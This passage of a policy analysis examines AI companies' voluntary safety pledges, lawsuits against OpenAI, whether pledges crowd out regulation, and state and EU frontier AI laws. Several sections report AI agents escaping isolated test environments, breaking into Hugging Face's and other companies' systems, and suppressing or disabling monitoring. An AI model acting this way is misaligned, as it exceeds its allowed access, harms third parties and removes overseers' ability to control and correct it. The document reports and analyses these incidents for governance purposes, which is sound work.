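Some of Anthropic's other reassurances didn't last either. A blog post on the August risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" within six months. Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in an automated filter related to chemical and biological weapons. In a letter to Congress, it called the hacking incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of the tests rather than a sign of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back, according to a list of criticisms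 relayed in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the letter better.

The public knows about most of these errors because Anthropic admitted them. A company that searched less thoroughly, or kept quiet about what it found, would have looked safer.

### OpenAI's assurances and the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment that should have been isolated and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to California's complaint, the attack lasted roughly two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents.

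In its complaint, California says OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, in environments secure enough to hold the models. But the state alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already got out, and that it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. No court has yet tested these allegations, but if the last one is true, it is very hard to reconcile with constant oversight.

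The California Attorney General adds that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That total could include both minor and serious lapses. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the break-in and the safeguards it had strengthened. Those steps may make OpenAI safer now, but they don't change whether its earlier assurances were accurate.

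The pledges OpenAI signed in 2023 and 2024 centred on testing models for dangerous abilities, and OpenAI was doing that when the agents escaped, so the break-in wasn't a simple breach of them. California objects that OpenAI removed safeguards from the models during its experiments, but Anthropic describes this as standard in hacking tests, since the point is to learn what a model can do without them. Without safeguards, the public's protection depends on isolation and monitoring, so assurances about both matter more than usual.

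Nothing suggests that Hugging Face had lowered its defences because of OpenAI's safety promises, and it would presumably have faced the same attack without them. The case is therefore strong evidence that a company's assurances can overstate its safety, but it provides little evidence that believing them causes harm. The assurances might have contributed indirectly if officials or OpenAI's own managers would otherwise have insisted on tighter controls.

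Officials have paid more attention since then. A coalition of state attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

### When a misleading safety claim costs money

None of the voluntary pledges sets a fine for breaking it, but a company that misleads people about safety can still be sued. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI for public nuisance and under the state's unfair competition law, which covers business practices likely to deceive the public. The nuisance claim depends on the danger OpenAI allegedly created, not on whether anyone believed its promises. Boone reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The state is also seeking civil penalties.

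Florida had already sued in June over the dangers of ChatGPT. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of marketing the chatbot aggressively while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings. Uthmeier brought the case partly under Florida's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices and wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. At least eight states were suing OpenAI over its chatbot by the time California filed its case. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it.

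Lawsuits like these could change the calculation in the sign-or-keep example. Keeping the promise cost the company 10 units, and breaking it cost 30 if outsiders found out, so the company kept it only if the chance of exposure was above about 33%. If exposure also brings a 50% chance of losing a lawsuit that costs 200 units, the expected loss from exposure rises to 130 units, and the company keeps its promise once the chance of exposure passes about 8%.

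How much this protects the public depends on the wording of the promise. A court can check a claim about current practice, such as "we monitor every test", against the company's records. Courts often treat a phrase such as "safety is core to our mission" as ordinary sales talk that no reasonable person would rely on. A promise about the future is usually deceptive only if the company made it without intending to keep it, and intent is hard to prove. Much of the language in AI pledges and safety frameworks would be hard to prove false because it includes qualifiers such as "as appropriate" and "may consider".

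Liability may therefore lead companies to promise less or to word their promises more vaguely. If people notice the vagueness and trust the company less, false assurance falls even though safety hasn't improved. If they don't notice, the company keeps their trust and avoids the legal risk.

Companies can also be penalised for being candid. Among the evidence against OpenAI, Bonta cited the company's own report that its internal agents were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Other companies may conclude that they should look less closely or publish less. Publishing less carries its own legal risk, since Florida's case is partly about concealment, and California's AI safety law separately bars misleading statements about whether a company follows its own framework. Looking less closely can avoid the concealment risk, because a company can't conceal a problem it never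 looked for.

Securities law adds another risk for companies that sell shares to the public, as Anthropic now does. In the United States, these companies must not mislead investors about facts that a reasonable investor would consider important. Shareholders who sue for fraud generally have to show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that they lost money when the truth came out. False statements in share offering documents are riskier for the company because investors can often sue without proving intent.

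Shareholders have to show a loss, which limits what they can do about broken safety pledges. Share prices didn't measurably react when companies missed their climate targets, and if they don't react to a broken AI pledge either, shareholders will have no loss to claim. A company can also satisfy securities law by warning investors plainly that its models are dangerous. That warning helps people deciding whether to buy the shares, but it doesn't protect people whose computers the models might attack.

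## Whether pledges weaken the push for regulation

Lawsuits like those against OpenAI can penalise a company after something goes wrong, but they don't give inspectors access to a model before its release. Such access would require a new law, and a pledge could make one less likely by persuading people that the companies have the problem under control.

A pledge could also strengthen the push for regulation. Companies that promise to test their models have admitted that testing is necessary and affordable, so they will find it harder to argue against a law that requires it. Which effect is stronger depends on who hears about the pledge and what they conclude from it.

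### Experiments on support for strict rules

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments on six environmental issues with three groups that can press for environmental laws: voters, activists and government officials. As a baseline, participants first said how much they supported a strict government rule. They then learned about a voluntary programme that either all or half of the companies in an industry had joined. How much the companies had agreed to do also varied.

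Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. So an industry that acts together may not need to offer much to reduce the pressure for regulation. Maxwell and colleagues' lobbying model depends on this kind of reaction, since its companies cut pollution just enough that the public doesn't bother to campaign. Malhotra and colleagues showed that professional campaigners and policymakers can react that way too.

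Lower support for a strict rule isn't always bad. If a ban on an insecticide would cost farmers a lot, and a voluntary limit would save most of the bees, people may be right to stop asking for the ban. The danger is that they stop because of a promise the companies don't keep.

Kim and colleagues doubted that the effect was large outside such experiments, and tested it with real companies. In their Coca-Cola study, half the participants learned about the company's pledges on plastic waste. The researchers also told some participants that Coca-Cola supported a proposed "bottle bill", under which customers get a deposit back when they return a bottle. They told others that Coca-Cola opposed the bill, and told the rest nothing about its position. Neither statement was deceptive, because Coca-Cola has supported such bills in some places and opposed them in others. Learning about the pledges made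 no statistically significant difference to support for the bill.

The Walmart study was designed to give a pledge the best possible chance of reducing support for regulation. It focused on neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees, because few people have firm opinions about them and Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect on that issue. Every participant also received arguments against regulation, so that nobody would feel awkward about opposing it. Participants were then asked about three rules: a complete ban, a ban on lawn and garden use, and a labelling requirement.

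People who had read about Walmart's efforts scored about 3 points higher on a 100-point scale of support for regulation than people who hadn't. When the researchers compared each person's answers before and after reading, support rose by about 5 points. The 3-point difference was about a seventh of a standard deviation. If the answers follow a bell curve, there is about a 54% chance that a random person who had read about Walmart would be more supportive than a random person who hadn't, compared with 50% if reading had no effect.

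Kim and colleagues also repeated the earlier experiment on an industry-wide programme and found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check on whether they had taken in the information, support fell by less than 2 points out of 100, and the result was only marginally significant.

| Experiment | What participants learned about | Support for regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Malhotra and colleagues | Modest voluntary programmes joined by half or all of an industry | Fell, most strongly when every company joined |
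| Kim and colleagues, Coca-Cola | One company's pledges on plastic waste | No significant change |
| Kim and colleagues, Walmart | One company's efforts to protect bees | Rose about 3 points out of 100 |
| Kim and colleagues, repeat of the earlier experiment | Action by a whole industry | No effect overall; fell by less than 2 points among people who had taken in the information |

Leaving out inattentive participants makes sense for testing the psychology, because nobody can react to a pledge they didn't notice. But many voters don't notice pledges either, so the full sample is probably the better guide to what a pledge does to public opinion.

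The results conflict less than they seem to. Walmart and Coca-Cola acted alone, so their competitors could carry on as before, and there was still an obvious reason for a law. That reason is weaker when a whole industry joins. Kim and colleagues cite another experiment in which individual companies' commitments moderately increased support for regulation, particularly among conservatives. Only Kim and colleagues' repeat of the whole-industry experiment directly contradicts the earlier finding, which suggests that the effect is either small or depends on details that differed between the two experiments.

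### Why one pledge can push opinion both ways

People who read about Walmart's efforts came to think the company was less likely to oppose the new rules, and people who thought so tended to support regulation more. But the readers also came to think the problem was already being fixed, and people who thought that tended to support regulation less. To illustrate with invented numbers, the first belief might add 6 points of support and the second subtract 3, leaving the 3-point rise that the researchers saw.

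This explanation is less certain than the overall effect. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned people to read about Walmart, so they can be fairly confident that the reading caused the rise. But they couldn't randomly assign what people then believed. Someone who readily thinks a problem is being fixed may also dislike regulation for other reasons, and the researchers could mistake that dislike for an effect of the belief.

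They had also expected two other effects. A voluntary effort might make a company more persuasive when it argues for or against a law, though Coca-Cola's pledges didn't have this effect. It might also change how serious people think the problem is. This second effect could matter more for AI than for soft drinks. Most people have already seen plastic litter, but a company's promise to test whether its model could help someone make a pathogen may be how many people first learn of that risk.

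The AI pledges have some of the features that weakened support for regulation most in the earlier experiments. Nearly every leading American developer signed the 2023 and 2024 pledges, and the promises were modest compared with a law that could block a release. A voter could reasonably take such a joint announcement to mean the industry is dealing with the danger.

However, AI is now a much more familiar subject than bee-killing insecticides. Most Americans were already worried about AI companies' efforts before the accord, and a pledge is less likely to change strongly held opinions. Participants in an experiment also read about a company's efforts without hearing what happened next. After AI companies signed pledges, they had to explain why their agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

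When a company is publicly shown to have broken its pledge, people should become less confident that the problem is being fixed, but the companies have still admitted that precautions are needed. Support for regulation could therefore end up higher than if they had never made a pledge. An experiment could test this by telling one group about an AI pledge, a second about the pledge and a later breach, and a third about the same conduct without mentioning the pledge. If knowing about the pledge makes no difference, the last two groups should support regulation equally.

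A change in public opinion may not change what a legislature does. If a pledge reduces support for an AI law from 70% to 68%, the law is still popular, and whatever was blocking it probably still is. A small change in officials' views could matter more. If 51 of 100 lawmakers support a bill and a pledge persuades two of them to wait, the bill fails. Malhotra and colleagues found an effect among officials as well as voters, which makes their results more worrying.

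Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their studies provide little evidence about companies that lobby regulators directly, or about campaigners who switch from demanding laws to demanding pledges. Campaign groups have limited staff, so grading companies' safety frameworks leaves them less time to work on a bill. AI campaigners don't seem to have stopped pushing for laws. In September 2026, consumer and AI safety groups told the Senate that voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards. But they might have had more time to lobby if there had been no pledges to monitor.

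### A delayed tax and fewer inspections

In March 1995, German industry associations pledged to try to cut carbon dioxide emissions or energy use per unit of output by up to 20% by 2005. In return, the government shelved plans for an energy tax. Industry expected the government to put voluntary action ahead of new rules and taxes.

The promise was weak because "up to 20%" could mean 5%, and total emissions could rise if output grew fast enough. The associations also measured their progress from 1987, so they could count cuts companies had already made. The next year, after criticism, they moved the starting point to 1990 and accepted monitoring by an economic research institute.

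Germany raised energy taxes in 1999, after a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens won power, though manufacturers paid reduced rates. The declaration may therefore have delayed the tax by about four years and helped industry get easier terms. But the earlier government might have dropped the tax even without the declaration. It worried that a tax would put German companies at a disadvantage, and European countries had failed to agree on a common one. In that case, the declaration gave ministers a respectable reason for a decision they would have made anyway.

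We can't tell from Germany's emissions whether the bargain was worthwhile, because much of East Germany's heavy industry closed after reunification in 1990, which would have cut emissions with or without a pledge or a tax.

Pledges can also weaken existing laws. Innes and Sam found in 2008 that inspectors visited 33/50 members less often. The legal limits on pollution stayed the same, but a member that exceeded them was less likely to be caught.

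Inspecting members less often can be a sensible use of inspectors' time. Suppose an agency makes 100 visits, half to members and half to non-members, and finds violations on 10% of member visits and 20% of non-member visits. It catches 5 + 10 = 15 violations. If it moves 20 visits from members to non-members, it catches 3 + 14 = 17. But if both groups break the rules equally often, moving the visits gains nothing, and members have less reason to be careful. Innes and Sam also concluded that 33/50 reduced emissions, so the lighter oversight may have been a fair exchange in that case.

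The same policy would be riskier in AI, because the companies that sign the most pledges also build the most capable models. An agency that inspected them less would shift its few experts to developers whose models can do less damage.

### The Senate on 29 September 2026

On the day that President Trump and six companies signed the White House accord, a single senator stopped a bill that would have given the government access to new AI models before their release. The push for a law had already been losing strength for more than two weeks, so the companies' promise may not have crowded out the law, although the timing makes it look that way.

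The push for regulation had looked strong earlier in September. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week. The negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming people. They wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

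A day after the first report, Gold (2026) wrote in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that senators disagreed about how far the bill should go. Four days later, a headline in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive while Trump remained opposed to regulation. By 16 September, the window for passing a law before the November elections was "essentially shut", according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told them that passing an AI bill would be impossible before the elections and probably in the short session after them. He was promoting a narrower bill that would require an AI "kill switch" controlled by the companies themselves.

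Hours before the accord, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill. Both senators leading the work, Ted Cruz (R-Texas) and Amy Klobuchar (D-Minnesota), told them so. Cruz said the parties still hadn't agreed on a bill and that he was frustrated by the delay.

The bill that failed that day was a different one. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had written it to be "as pared down as possible", he said in remarks quoted in Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). It would have set up an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to write enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers of the most advanced models would have had to:

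- give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release;
- put safety plans in place;
- report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

Compared with the accord, the bill would have given the government a role before each release, and its standards would have been enforceable.

Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Cruz objected. According to Roll Call, he said the bill would give too much authority to the safety board and the Commerce Department, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to address the growing patchwork of state laws, and warned against legislating hastily.

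Cruz would very probably have objected even without the accord. The accord was not among the reasons in that account, and the White House published the text only later in the day, though he may well have known it was coming. He had his own views on what a law should contain and was still working on a rival bill with Klobuchar and the Senate majority leader, John Thune. Even if he had stayed silent, any of the other 99 senators could have objected. After the Senate, the bill would still have had to pass the House and be signed by a president who opposed regulation.

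Suppose the bill had roughly a 2% chance of becoming law that autumn without the accord and a 1% chance with it. The accord would have halved the bill's chances, but the bill had a 98% chance of failing even without it. Its failure is therefore almost no evidence about the accord's effect.

House Speaker Mike Johnson's response is better evidence of crowding out. After the White House meeting, he promised that Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel" but didn't commit to writing legislation. Instead, Roll Call reported, he praised the industry's "statement of principles" and its layers of internal and external review. If a pledge weakened the push for regulation, politicians would use it this way to answer people who want a law. When a reporter asked Trump why anyone should trust the companies to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people." Basu took the accord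 to mean that self-regulation was now Washington's formal response to that year's AI safety failures.

But Johnson and Trump may simply have found a new argument for a position they already held. Trump opposed regulation before the accord. The accord crowded out a law only if someone who would otherwise have supported one changed their mind or lost interest.

The senators who wanted a law didn't seem to lose interest. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies heading for the biggest stock market listings in history would regulate themselves rather than maximise their value. He wanted the Senate to return to the issue after the elections, or sooner if there was a catastrophe. In a newspaper article published the same day, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called for compulsory testing. Two days after the objection, Warner said he would keep pushing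 his bill, Belmore reported. In early December, the Associated Press published *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

The accord might even help supporters of regulation. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, suggested finding out which "self-imposed regs" the companies thought they could live with, perhaps with some sort of certification, to help get a process started. Trump has also signed a document that says turning its steps into law may make sense. Since 29 September, a Republican who wants to require outside audits has been able to point out that the president and six AI companies have endorsed them.

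We can also infer little from the timing about why the companies signed. If they wanted to head off a law, we would expect them to act when one seemed close, as it did on 10 September, but they signed after the immediate threat had faded. They may still have wanted to head off a law, if they started work on the accord while the threat was strong or were thinking about the next Congress. Or they may have cared more about alarm over the break-ins and a president who wanted something to announce.

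### How much a pledge must achieve to make up for a lost law

A pledge that makes a law less likely can still be worth having if it does enough good itself. How much good is enough depends on how beneficial the law would be and how much the pledge reduces its chance of passing.

Suppose a law would deliver 100 units of safety benefit and has a 40% chance of passing. Without a pledge, the expected benefit is 0.4 × 100 = 40. Suppose also that a pledge cuts the chance of the law to 25%. If the law passes, it requires everything the pledge promised, so the pledge adds something only in the other 75% of cases. If the pledge delivers *b* units in those cases, the expected benefit is 25 + 0.75*b*. The pledge therefore raises the expected benefit above 40 only if *b* is more than 20.

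A pledge that delivers 10 units brings the total to 25 + 7.5 = 32.5, which is worse than having no pledge.

More generally, if a law would bring a benefit of *L*, and a pledge reduces its chance from *p* to *q*, the pledge helps only if

*b* > (*p* − *q*)*L* / (1 − *q*).

For a law worth 100 that starts with a 40% chance, the pledge has to deliver the following amounts:

| Chance of the law with the pledge | Benefit at which the pledge breaks even |
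|---|---|
| 39% | 1.6 |
| 35% | 7.7 |
| 25% | 20 |
| 10% | 33.3 |
| 0% | 40 |

A weak pledge is fine as long as it has little effect on the chance of passing a law. If a law has a 40% chance of passing and a pledge would achieve a tenth as much, the pledge does more harm than good once it lowers that chance below about 33%. Evidence from the chemical industry and from climate targets suggests that unchecked pledges usually have modest effects, so even a small drop in the chance of a law would make them harmful overall.

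In the sign-or-keep example, a company gained 15 units when its pledge cut the chance of a costly law from 40% to 25%. It gains those 15 units whether the pledge delivers 10 units of safety or 30. A company can therefore have good reason to sign a pledge that leaves the public worse off, even if it keeps its promise.

A pledge passes the test much more easily if it makes a law more likely. Suppose the chance rises from 40% to 50%, perhaps because the companies have shown that audits are practical. The expected benefit is at least 50, even if the pledge does nothing else. The pledge could do up to 20 units of harm if no law passes, for instance through false assurance, and still be no worse overall than having no pledge.

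A pledge can also weaken a law without making it less likely to pass. Suppose the chance of passage stays at 40%, but lawmakers copy the pledge's mild terms, so the law is worth 70 units instead of 100. Its expected benefit falls from 40 to 28. The pledge applies alone in the other 60% of cases, so it again has to deliver more than 20 units there to produce a net gain. Counting how many bills pass would miss this kind of crowding out.

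The formula leaves out any harm a pledge prevents before a law could take effect. The 10-unit pledge fell 7.5 units short, so it would break even if it prevented 7.5 units of harm in that time. This is the main argument for adopting a pledge quickly, and it is stronger when legislation is slow and models are improving fast. It holds only if the companies change their practices before a law could take effect.

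A federal law might also replace state laws that already do some good, as the Senate negotiators' draft would have done. If a law worth 100 units overrides state rules worth 60, it adds only 40, and the break-even point in the main example falls from 20 units to 8. If the federal law is weaker than the rules it replaces, a pledge that prevents it from passing does some good even if the companies ignore their promises.

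These calculations suggest that the accord did little harm through its effect on Warner's bill. If it reduced the bill's chance of passing that autumn from 2% to 1%, it only has to achieve about 1% of what the bill would have done to make up for that. The accord could do more harm in the next Congress. If a law worth 100 units would have a 50% chance of passing there, and the accord reduces that to 40%, the accord has to deliver more than 16.7 units in the cases where no law passes.

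Nobody knows these chances, and people who disagree about the accord may really be disagreeing about them. Someone who thinks Trump would never sign a strong law can welcome almost any pledge, but someone who thinks such a law is close should demand a lot from a pledge. The companies' first deadline under the accord, to hire outside auditors, is 31 December 2026, just before the new Congress meets. Lawmakers will be able to see whether the companies met it before deciding how urgently they need a law.

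## How pledges have become legal duties

While bills stalled in the US Senate, California and New York passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The European Union has similar rules. Companies had been doing this voluntarily since 2023, so these laws are the best support in AI for the idea that pledges encourage regulation. But the two state laws mostly require what companies were already doing, and they leave out the promise to stop.

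### How a promise can prepare a law

Legislators regulating a new technology have to specify what companies must do, but they usually understand the work less well than the companies do. If a dozen companies have already published documents that set danger thresholds and describe safeguards, a bill can require that kind of document. People interviewed for Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* said the 2023 commitments let policymakers "see prototypes of potential policies in action".

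When companies keep a promise, they also show that it is practical to keep. A company that has published a framework for two years can't easily argue that a legal duty to publish one would ruin it. Legislators learn much less about the burden of a promise that nobody has yet had to act on, such as a promise to pause for a long time.

Careful companies may also want a law that binds their rivals. In the earlier example of close competition, keeping a promise cost a company 15 units less if its rivals kept theirs too. A law that made every company keep the promise would save a careful company those 15 units, so the company would support the law even if the paperwork cost it 5.

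Anthropic made this argument for California's bill, SB 53. The Assembly's analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025), quotes a letter in which the company warned that without the law, AI developers could face "growing incentives to dial back" their safety programmes to compete. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, partly because they thought a $1 million fine was excessive for what might be a paperwork error.

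### From company policies to law

METR introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023. Twelve companies had published one by the time California passed its law, about sixteen months after the Seoul pledge.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. This requirement applies to companies that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before and have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It does not cover models trained with less computing power, however capable they are.

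The framework must describe how the company handles ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and the use of models inside the company. It covers catastrophic risks, where a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

SB 53 doesn't set a standard for any of these subjects. According to the Assembly's analysis, developers have to explain "whether and how" they manage the risks. A company that said it used no outside assessors might well comply, as it might under the Seoul terms.

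SB 53 is stricter about timing and honesty than the Seoul commitments. A large developer must publish a report on each new frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessments, by the day it releases the model. A late report like Google's in 2025 could now lead to a fine. Large developers also must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, though the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

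New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to change it, and she signed the changes on 27 March 2026. The changes replaced much of the bill with text from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle the same ten subjects. They must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers, will receive the reports.

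In Europe, the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Code of Practice of July 2025 sets out one way to comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that following the code is voluntary, but companies that don't follow it must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

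The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signers to write a "state-of-the-art" framework and carry it out. They must usually define measurable levels of risk and explain in advance which risks they will accept. They must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of approving it. The public may see much less, because signers have to publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks.

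| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must publish | Framework, and a report on each new model | Framework, and a report on each new model | Summaries, if needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Must it follow its framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it relies on the code |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of yearly sales |
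| Main enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

The Seoul pause commitment remains only in the European code, not in either state law. The code's signers may go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable under their own criteria. METR found in December 2025 that eight of the twelve published frameworks gave conditions for halting development. California requires a company to follow such a condition only while it is in the company's framework, and the company can choose whether to include or remove it.

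### Whether the pledges led to the laws

California's legislators wrote in the law that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all developers were reporting consistently or in enough detail. They modeled the law on the companies' practice and used the gaps in reporting as a reason to pass it.

The bill's supporters made a similar argument. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) quotes the Secure AI Project, a sponsor of the bill, as saying the framework requirement was "in line with voluntary commitments that companies have already made". The group also called the requirements minimal compared with what large companies were already doing. Anthropic wrote that the requirements would "formalize practices" that it, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft all followed.

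None of these passages mentions Seoul, and Anthropic had published its framework before that summit. The practice of publishing frameworks clearly influenced the law, but the Seoul pledge influenced it only to the extent that it spread that practice.

California might have passed a law even if companies had made no pledges. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required written safety protocols, shutdown mechanisms and outside audits, and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, and SB 53 put some of its recommendations into law.

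A majority of California's legislators supported a much stronger law than SB 53 before most of the Seoul signers had published a framework. The pledges therefore probably did more to shape SB 53 than to bring it about. They may also have made it easier for Newsom to sign, since the bill required little that the leading companies weren't already doing.

New York adds little independent evidence. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the bill the legislature passed in June 2025, doesn't mention voluntary frameworks. The final law does, in almost the same words as California's, so New York probably copied that reference along with the other text it borrowed from California.

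In Europe, the legal duty may resemble the Seoul pledge without having come from it. The code covers much of the same ground as the Seoul text, including thresholds, safeguards and a rule about when to stop, but its recitals and commitments cite the AI Act and never mention Seoul. The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024, two months before the Seoul summit, so the pledge can't be the reason the duty exists.

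Voluntary pledges could still have influenced the code's details. The drafters revised the code over several rounds with feedback from AI providers, civil society and independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. Companies that already had frameworks could use those rounds to argue for rules that matched them. But the pledges and the code could also be similar because the same small group of experts advised both companies and governments.

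### Whether the laws lock in a weak standard

The main objection to turning pledges into law is that the companies wrote the pledges. Legislators who copy what the industry already does may demand less than if they had started from scratch, and the resulting law may be hard to change.

In 2000 the economists Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell modelled how a leading firm can get a weaker standard by committing itself before the regulator acts. Suppose a regulator is choosing between two levels of security for AI companies:

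| | Benefit to the public | Cost if companies start from nothing | Cost if they have already built the basic level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| High | 75 | 40 | 20 |

If the companies have built nothing, the high level is better, with a net benefit of 35 instead of 30. But if they have already built the basic level, rebuilding to meet the high one would cost 20 and add only 15 in benefits. The regulator therefore accepts the basic level, so the companies get a weaker rule by moving first.

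This could happen with data centres, which are expensive to rebuild, but a framework is a document that a company can revise cheaply. In California and New York, the likelier danger was political. When a strict bill ran into trouble, the companies' existing practice offered legislators a milder version that more people could accept. Both states weakened their bills considerably before the final version:

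| | Earlier version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| California: independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| California: maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| New York: releasing a model that poses an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | Banned | No ban |
| New York: maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The pledges may not be to blame for these changes. Hochul objected that New York's original bill would impose "broad compliance obligations" without being specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Companies would presumably have lobbied against strict rules even without the pledges. Without a milder version to fall back on, the states might have ended up with no law, as California did in 2024. If a weak law is certain to pass and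 is worth 70% as much as a strong one, it is the better choice unless the strong one has more than a 70% chance of passing.

The state laws also leave companies free to lower their own standards. In California, a company can change its framework without anyone's approval if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Suppose a framework promises a safety test every three months, and the next is due on 30 June. The company risks a fine if it skips the test, but if it changes the interval to six months on 15 June, it can skip the test legally, and the public may not find out until mid-July.

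New York has the same rule, so both laws let companies change their commitments, as the Seoul terms did, but set a deadline for explaining the change. SB 53 didn't stop Anthropic from dropping its unilateral pause commitment less than eight weeks after the law took effect, even though the company had supported the bill as a way to keep developers from cutting back. The duty to explain still has some value, because a company that gives a misleading reason could be breaking the law.

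Europe's code puts more limits on how a signer can revise its framework. The signer has to keep the framework at least "state-of-the-art", record how and why it changed, and send each update to the AI Office within five business days. At least once a year, the signer must also assess whether the framework is adequate and list any times it failed to follow the framework.

Samwald and colleagues define "best practice" as what providers of the most advanced models accept as best. One company's improvement could therefore raise the standard for the others. If they all cut back their safety measures together, the standard could fall, though the AI Office could still object that the measures no longer kept the risks acceptable.

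The laws also differ in how easily officials can strengthen them. New York's new office can add reporting and publication requirements by regulation. In California, the Department of Technology will review the law's main definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend that the legislature change them.

### Enforcement so far

No fine under SB 53 appears to have become public in the law's first eleven months. The California Attorney General didn't cite SB 53 on the first page of the complaint against OpenAI, but it could still be relevant to that case because the state is using its unfair competition law, which also covers business practices that break other laws.

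SB 53's reporting rule does not clearly cover the Hugging Face break-in. Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which mostly means one that causes death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The only other kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An attack that injures nobody and does limited damage would count only if it involved such deception.

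New York's original bill would also have covered models acting without a user's request and critical failures of a company's controls, if these gave evidence of increased risk. The final law uses California's narrower definition. The European code specifically covers cyberattacks, and signers must report a serious one within five days of learning that their model was involved.

The European Commission may be the first regulator to test these duties. In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by 6 December the EU was assessing the two companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month.

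The possible fines are much larger than in California. For a company with $50 billion in yearly sales, a 3% fine is $1.5 billion, while SB 53's maximum for one violation is $1 million.

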